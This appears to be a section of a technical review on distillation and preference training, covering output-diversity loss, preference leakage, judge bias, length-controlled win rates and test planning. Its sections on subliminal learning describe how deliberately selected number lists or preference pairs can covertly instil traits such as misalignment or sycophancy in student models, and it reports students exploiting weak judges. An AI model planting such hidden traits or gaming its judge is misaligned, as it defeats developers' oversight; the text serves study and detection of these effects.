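Amplifying small preferences can also make a student's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning after each post-training stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

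| Version | Change during SFT | Change during DPO | Change during reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's SFT data came from two teachers, while Instruct's came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the narrower data caused Think's larger early loss, which left DPO little to remove. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrower data, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and the two versions used different DPO data.

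Some of the loss of variety is an improvement, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When the team compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP, a programming test, and 83% remained on IFEval. The loss is harder to justify on questions with no right answer. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics.

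Ordinary quality tests can miss a loss of variety. In story writing, a model judge preferred both trained versions to the base model more than 97% of the time, even though variety had fallen by 63%. Counting distinct words can also miss the loss, because the trained models often expressed the same ideas in different words.

Loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than their target data, and that further fine-tuning can correct too little or too much variety. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-training methods that favour diverse chosen answers, or allow ties so that training need not reject one of two equally good answers.

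### Whether a shared teacher makes students alike

Models from different companies often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71–82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or text from other models could be responsible, but developers disclose too little to confirm this.

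*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original comparison exaggerates the problem because its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20–32% still passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

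Neither study changed only the teacher, so neither shows that sharing a teacher makes students alike. Liu and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They used Llama models with known political and social leanings as teachers, and students from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families acquired these leanings through distillation on data with no explicit opinion questions. A direct test would train one set of students with a shared teacher, train copies of the same students with a different teacher each, and compare how similar the students are within each group.

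Prompting may recover some variety in a model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use are not enough, but the change they tested was turning off the model's reasoning.

### Traits hidden in data that looks harmless

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes their experiments. For example, a teacher model instructed to love owls continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed outputs that broke the required format and trained a student model on the rest by SFT. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the teacher's, although language models that inspected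 the numbers could not identify the animal. Misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student in this way.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later found weak transfer between different base models, though transfer was strongest when the base model was shared.

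The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training (the standing instruction before a conversation). Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

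Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and concluded that LoRA causes the transfer. Feng and colleagues disagree. In their main test, a student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% of the time with full training, but full training also transferred the trait when they used far more data. Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from data that had not affected a Llama student, and the trait then appeared after a change in training. Therefore, if one student does not acquire a trait, that does not prove that the data is clean.

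These experiments trained students on text that the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone can pass on a trait. A neutral Qwen student wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model, biased towards one animal, labelled them as chosen or rejected. DPO on the cat-biased model's labels raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, while reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9. The effect was weakest for pandas.

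The risk from ordinary verdicts is less certain, because Magistrali and colleagues used the same model as judge and student and took the labels from the judge's internal probabilities. They ran only a preliminary test of judges that write their verdicts.

### Hidden effects in ordinary preference data

Preference data can have hidden effects even without a shared base model. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected preference pairs from existing datasets without writing new text. Students trained on the selected pairs took on a chosen behaviour, such as adopting a persona or replying in Spanish, even though the dataset contained no Spanish. According to the abstract, the same selection worked on models with different architectures.

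The explanation rests on an approximate pattern in language models:

**log-probability of an answer ≈ vector for the prompt and answer · vector for the system prompt**

Almost every answer fits a given instruction slightly better or worse than average, even if its subject is unrelated. The difference within one preference pair has almost no effect on the student, but thousands of pairs that lean the same way can add up. Suppose each of 25,000 pairs pushes the student 0.02 units towards a trait, which is too little for anyone reading the pairs one at a time to notice. Each pair also adds a random push of typical size 1 in either direction. The small pushes total 500, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 158.

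Lecture notes from MIT describe such data as drawing out tendencies the model already has rather than teaching it something new. That would help explain why the effect can pass between model families.

Hu and colleagues confirmed the result with more serious traits. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs to encourage either sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, then trained five students with DPO, four of them unrelated to the model that guided the selection. All five showed more of the target trait than either the original models or students trained on random pairs.

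The researchers in both studies chose the pairs deliberately, so the results show that someone could tamper with a dataset in this way, but not how often ordinary filtering by a teacher has such an effect by accident. Raising beta is no protection, since Feng and colleagues found that a higher beta strengthened the transfer of the hidden trait, even though it holds the student closer to the reference model.

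### What each check can reveal

| Possible inheritance | Check | Whether reading the pairs would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Political or cultural leanings | Questions on contested topics before SFT, after SFT and after DPO | Partly, if the developer counts the positions in chosen and rejected answers |
| Refusal habits | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful, at the same three points | Often, if refusals appear in the pairs |
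| One group's judgements | Labels from several groups of people on a sample of pairs | No, because there is nothing to compare the labels with |
| Loss of variety | Many answers to each prompt, compared by meaning | No |
| Similarity to the teacher's other students | Students trained with a second teacher | No |
| Hidden traits | Open-ended tasks, a second teacher, and a search for an instruction that fits the data | No |

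A value questionnaire needs enough questions to detect a modest shift. With one answer to each of 550 questions, a share of answers near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. For a topic with 50 questions, the margin is about 14 points, which could be large enough to hide the changes that Bhatia and colleagues measured after DPO on UltraFeedback. The questionnaire should also include topics that the training data does not cover, since leanings can spread to them.

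For the second-teacher test, the developer keeps the SFT model, prompts, answers and settings the same and replaces only the original teacher's labels with a second teacher's. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses a similar design to compare feedback from simulated groups of mostly Democratic and mostly Republican users. Training twice on the original teacher's labels with different random seeds shows how much students differ by chance. If the two teachers' students differ by more than that, the labels are the likely cause.

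If the students do not differ, both teachers may still share a leaning that only labels from people would reveal. Changing the labels also does not affect traits in the answers themselves, so to test for those, the developer has to replace the model that wrote the answers as well.

Hidden traits are the hardest to find because the developer may not know what to look for. Direct questions can miss them. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Tests should include stories, advice and ordinary conversation, and should be run with both the training and deployment system prompts.

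Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, can check a dataset for a hidden trait before any student is trained. It searches for a readable system prompt that makes an unchanged open-weight model fit the dataset better. On the number lists, it recovered a prompt containing the right animal's name in 18 of 20 runs. On the selected preference pairs, at least one of three runs came close to the hidden trait for almost every student model, while random pairs almost always produced generic prompts. Some runs on the selected pairs missed the trait completely, so a developer should repeat the search and not treat a generic result as proof that the data is safe.

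## Testing the student without relying on the teacher

Checks for inherited traits show what else a student has learned. The developer also has to test whether its answers have improved. Having the teacher grade them is the quickest test, but it is circular because the student was trained to match the teacher's preferences.

### Why the teacher's grade is weak evidence

When the teacher also grades the student, a higher grade may show only that the student agrees more closely with the teacher. This limits the main result in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, where GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such grades can mislead. They trained small Qwen3 judges on ratings from the much larger gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges to reward students in reinforcement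 learning while gpt-oss-120b scored the same students separately. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, their scores kept rising after gpt-oss-120b's had begun to fall, so a developer who saw only the small judges' scores would have continued training. One round of DPO on fixed pairs gives a student less opportunity to exploit a judge, but repeated on-policy rounds are closer to this reinforcement learning setup.

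*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a rise from 23.1% to 80.0% that came from converging to the judge rather than to the task. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. The paper also reports six attempts to improve a judge of code quality, using 54 repositories that experts had labelled. Stricter definitions and extra verification steps did not get the judge past its accuracy ceiling. Making the judge write its reasons before its score added 9.3 points, or five repositories, but it still matched the experts on only 52% of the repositories.

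### Preference leakage

Replacing the teacher with a different judge helps less if the new judge is related to the teacher, because preference leakage can still inflate the student's score. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data: they may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

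To measure the leakage, the team trained two copies of Mistral 7B by SFT on answers to the same 30,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the answers for one copy and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the other. Both teachers then compared the two students on AlpacaEval.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

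For each student, the calculation compares the win rate from its own teacher with the average from both judges:

**excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate**

The excess is 19.9% for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% for Gemini's. The leakage score is the average of the two, 18.4%. It is a relative measure, so a developer can't correct a win rate by subtracting 18.4 points. In this example, the win rate each teacher gave its own student was about 9 points above the average of the two judges.

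The next table gives the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers under different conditions.

| Training and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, judged by the teacher itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT on text from a model that had copied the teacher | 17.8–18.3% | 20.7–26.3% | 19.3–22.3% |
| SFT, judged by a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
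| SFT, judged by an older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO on the teacher's verdicts, judged by the teacher | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four examples from the teacher in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites these results as about 24% for the same model and 3–9% for the same family. Those figures are correct, but they are for students that copied answers. The DPO figure of 5.2% is closer to what a student trained only on verdicts would show. It is weak evidence of any leakage, because the figure for another pair of teachers moved from −1.5% to 4.5% on Arena-Hard when Li and colleagues reworded the judges' prompt. A student whose chosen answers include the teacher's own text could fall anywhere between the copying and verdict-only cases.

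The results have no separate row for unrelated models. For one pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the score was close to zero (−0.1% with a Mistral student and 1.7% with a Qwen one) even though each judge was grading its own student. Both judges could still be biased, because the score reflects only preferences on which they differ and would not show a style that both overrate.

Much of the leakage came from style and format. When Li and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling a judge to be impartial did not help. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths.

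### Why another family is not fully independent

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap from models' answers to multiple-choice questions:

**similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

The level of agreement expected by chance depends on how accurate the two models are, so two strong models don't look similar just because both are usually right. Nine judges then marked other models' written answers to the same questions without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, including models from outside its family. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks were still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked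 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so independent judges may be getting harder to find.

It is still worth using different judges for training and testing. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), one judge supplied training labels for search models and a second judge tested them. On the second judge's labels, a small student had a ranking score of 0.771, while the larger model that had taught it scored 0.577. The paper suggests this was because the larger model had learned quirks of the first judge that the second did not share. It also cautions that "leakage-free" describes only the experiment,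 not the two judges' original training data.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

Length is the one bias that AlpacaEval corrects directly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

**chance of a win = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)**

**length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)**

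The model term reflects how good the student is in general, and the prompt term reflects how hard the request is. The regression estimates φ, which describes how length affects the judge's choice between this student and its opponent. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. To get the corrected win rate, the method sets the length term to zero for every prompt and averages the predictions.

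Suppose for one prompt the model and prompt terms add to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the student's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The student's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to σ(−0.4), or 40%.

AlpacaEval's length correction makes its score much harder to raise by padding. Asking GPT-4 Preview to be concise or detailed moved its plain win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where real users compare models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues got these results with AlpacaEval's standard judge and opponent, so they may not hold for others.

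Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama 3 student's rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. The regression used to control for length also needs both short and long answers from a model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate may be poor if a student almost never writes short ones.

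A larger disagreement appears when people judge the answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's normal answers with answers it wrote under three other instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate from people | Plain win rate from GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
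| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled figures are 7 to 24 points away from the human ones. The two measure different things, although Hu and colleagues treat the gap as a fault in the method. People judged the answers as written, while length control estimates which answers would win if they were equally long. If readers value the extra detail in longer answers, length control removes a real benefit from the score.

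An alternative to ordinary AlpacaEval compares each answer with a reference of similar length. On this test, DPO improved the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 3.2 points, compared with 4.7 on ordinary AlpacaEval. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 7.0 and 8.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained, but some of it depended on answer length.

Length control does not correct for factual errors, flattery or preference leakage. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* also cites evidence that a model can reach a high length-controlled win rate without giving useful answers.

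### A test plan

No single test can answer all of these objections, so a developer needs several.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another family | A gain that only the teacher and its relatives reward | Biases that most models share |
| Tasks with checkable answers | A gain in presentation alone | Qualities that no program can check |
| Blind comparison by people | A gain that only models value | Errors that people overlook |
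| A prompted teacher with the same information | A win over an opponent at a disadvantage | Whether a better prompt exists |
| An SFT control on the same prompts | A gain that copying would also have produced | Which part of the pairs helped |
| Tests outside the task | Unnoticed damage to other abilities | Abilities that nobody tests |

The new judge should be unrelated to the teacher and to any model that wrote training answers, and two such judges are better than one. For example, *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives the same pairs to a Gemini model and a GPT model in random order and reports how often the two models agree.

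Tasks with checkable answers show whether a judge's opinion tracks real quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compared judges' choices between candidate tables with a score calculated from the correct table. The judges did not reliably choose the better candidates more often than random selection did. Even in an open-ended task, a program or a careful reader can usually check something, such as whether a tutor's reply repeats a wrong number.

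For the human comparison, the developer should hide the models' names, randomise the order and recruit people who resemble the eventual users. People can judge answers differently from a model, as they did when GPT-5 ranked its own tutoring replies above the student's. It helps to let them mark both answers as unacceptable, because otherwise a student can win with a poor answer if the other is worse.

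The teacher's prompt should contain everything the student receives, including reference solutions, along with the rubric used for the labels and a few good examples from the training set.

The SFT control starts from the same model as the DPO run, trains on the chosen answers to the same prompts, and is tuned just as carefully. A weak control makes DPO look better than it is. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, SFT on older UltraFeedback answers lowered the Llama student's length-controlled win rate from 31.7% to 24.0% after ten epochs, probably because many of the models that wrote those answers were weaker than the student. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no SFT control on the teacher's own answers. They also suggest a second control for on-policy training: running ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs for the same number of updates, to show whether the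 later rounds add anything.

A developer needs to run tests outside the task on every student they intend to release. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on political leanings, distillation on maths problems raised one student's GSM8K accuracy and lowered that of two others.

The developer should set the test prompts aside before training and use different prompts to choose settings. Public benchmarks can overlap with public training data. A text search found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in the UltraFeedback data used for *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. That is too few to matter much, but the search would have missed reworded copies.

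### How many comparisons to collect

A small test can easily miss a real preference. Suppose people choose the student's answer a share p of the time. The following formula gives the number of independent comparisons needed to tell p from 50%:

**comparisons = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² ÷ (p − 0.5)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 55% preference, the calculation is (0.98 + 0.418)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 780.

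| True preference for the student | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are therefore just enough to detect a 55% preference. With 35 dialogues, the GPT-5 tutoring study could reliably detect only preferences of about 73% or more. At the $1 per human comparison assumed earlier, 780 comparisons cost $780, which is more than many projects spend on the teacher's labels.

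Comparing two students directly takes fewer comparisons than testing each against a third model. With two separate tests against the third model, the developer would need about 1,560 comparisons per student to tell a 55% win rate from a 50% one. Using the same prompts in both tests and analysing the results in pairs can reduce that number.

AlpacaEval's software also prints an uncertainty for the length-controlled win rate, but it describes only how well the regression fits, not how much the result might change with different prompts. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, this uncertainty never exceeded 0.26 points. The plain win rate's standard error of about 1.8 points is a more realistic guide.

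### Ties, repeated prompts and single training runs

Ties reduce the information in a test. If 20% of comparisons are ties, the developer needs about 975 comparisons to get 780 with a winner. The report should give wins, losses and ties separately. Counting a tie as half a win is reasonable, but counting it as a full win can make a student seem better than its opponent when it lost more comparisons than it won.

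Several comparisons based on one prompt are not independent, because a student that handles the prompt badly may lose all of them. With m comparisons per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the equivalent number of independent comparisons is:

**effective comparisons = total ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

If 780 comparisons come from 78 prompts with ten each, and the correlation ρ between comparisons on the same prompt is 0.3, they provide as much information as about 210 independent comparisons. Using more prompts is therefore better than collecting more comparisons on the same ones.

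Even thousands of comparisons measure only the student tested, and training again with a different random seed may give a different result. In the single runs of *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, small changes in set-up seem to have mattered. Two runs of the full procedure in separate configurations scored 45.3% and 43.9%, with average answers of 3,786 and 5,324 characters. A third version, with the same minimum rating gap but different scripts and a cap on training steps, scored 37.7%. That drop is about as large as the effect of removing the teacher's reference answers.

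If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. Averaging three runs of each method lowers that 5.5-point threshold to about 3.2. A developer who can't run every variant three times should at least repeat the final student and its SFT control.

### A student trained on instructors' preferences

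*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) avoided the circular test by having people supply both the training preferences and the final judgements. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B to write comments on homework for a university probability course. For each piece of work, a teaching assistant saw one comment from this model and one from GPT-4o, and could pick either, edit one or write a new comment. An edited or new comment became the chosen answer in two pairs, each with one of the original suggestions as the rejected answer. After each assignment, the team ran DPO on the new pairs, 1,408 on average. Each run took about seven hours on three GPUs.

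Ten current and former members of the course staff then compared comments on three problems without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in 3.0%. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful, giving them 3.13 out of 5 and GPT-4o's 2.79. An earlier SFT version scored 2.82.

This is better evidence that a small model can beat a prompted larger one than most results from model judges. The preferences contained information GPT-4o lacked about how this particular staff liked to explain things. In this case, a model judge agreed with the people. GPT-4o scored the student's comments 0.72 and its own 0.66 on a version of Scarlatos and colleagues' rubric.

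The comparison still falls short of the test plan in some respects. Woodrow and colleagues do not report giving GPT-4o examples of comments the staff had preferred, and such examples might have closed part of the gap. The SFT version was trained on comments from past courses, so it was not a control on the same prompts. The trained model also relied on GPT-4o to identify what to comment on in each piece of work. Many of the judgements were related because there were only three problems, so the reported p-value of 0.007 may overstate the certainty.

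In the course, assistants picked the DPO model's comments more often than GPT-4o's on all three assignments with usable data, by 1.5 to 13.7 points. They wrote their own comments in 49–69% of cases, which suggests that they often found neither suggestion good enough. The team did not measure whether the comments helped anyone learn.
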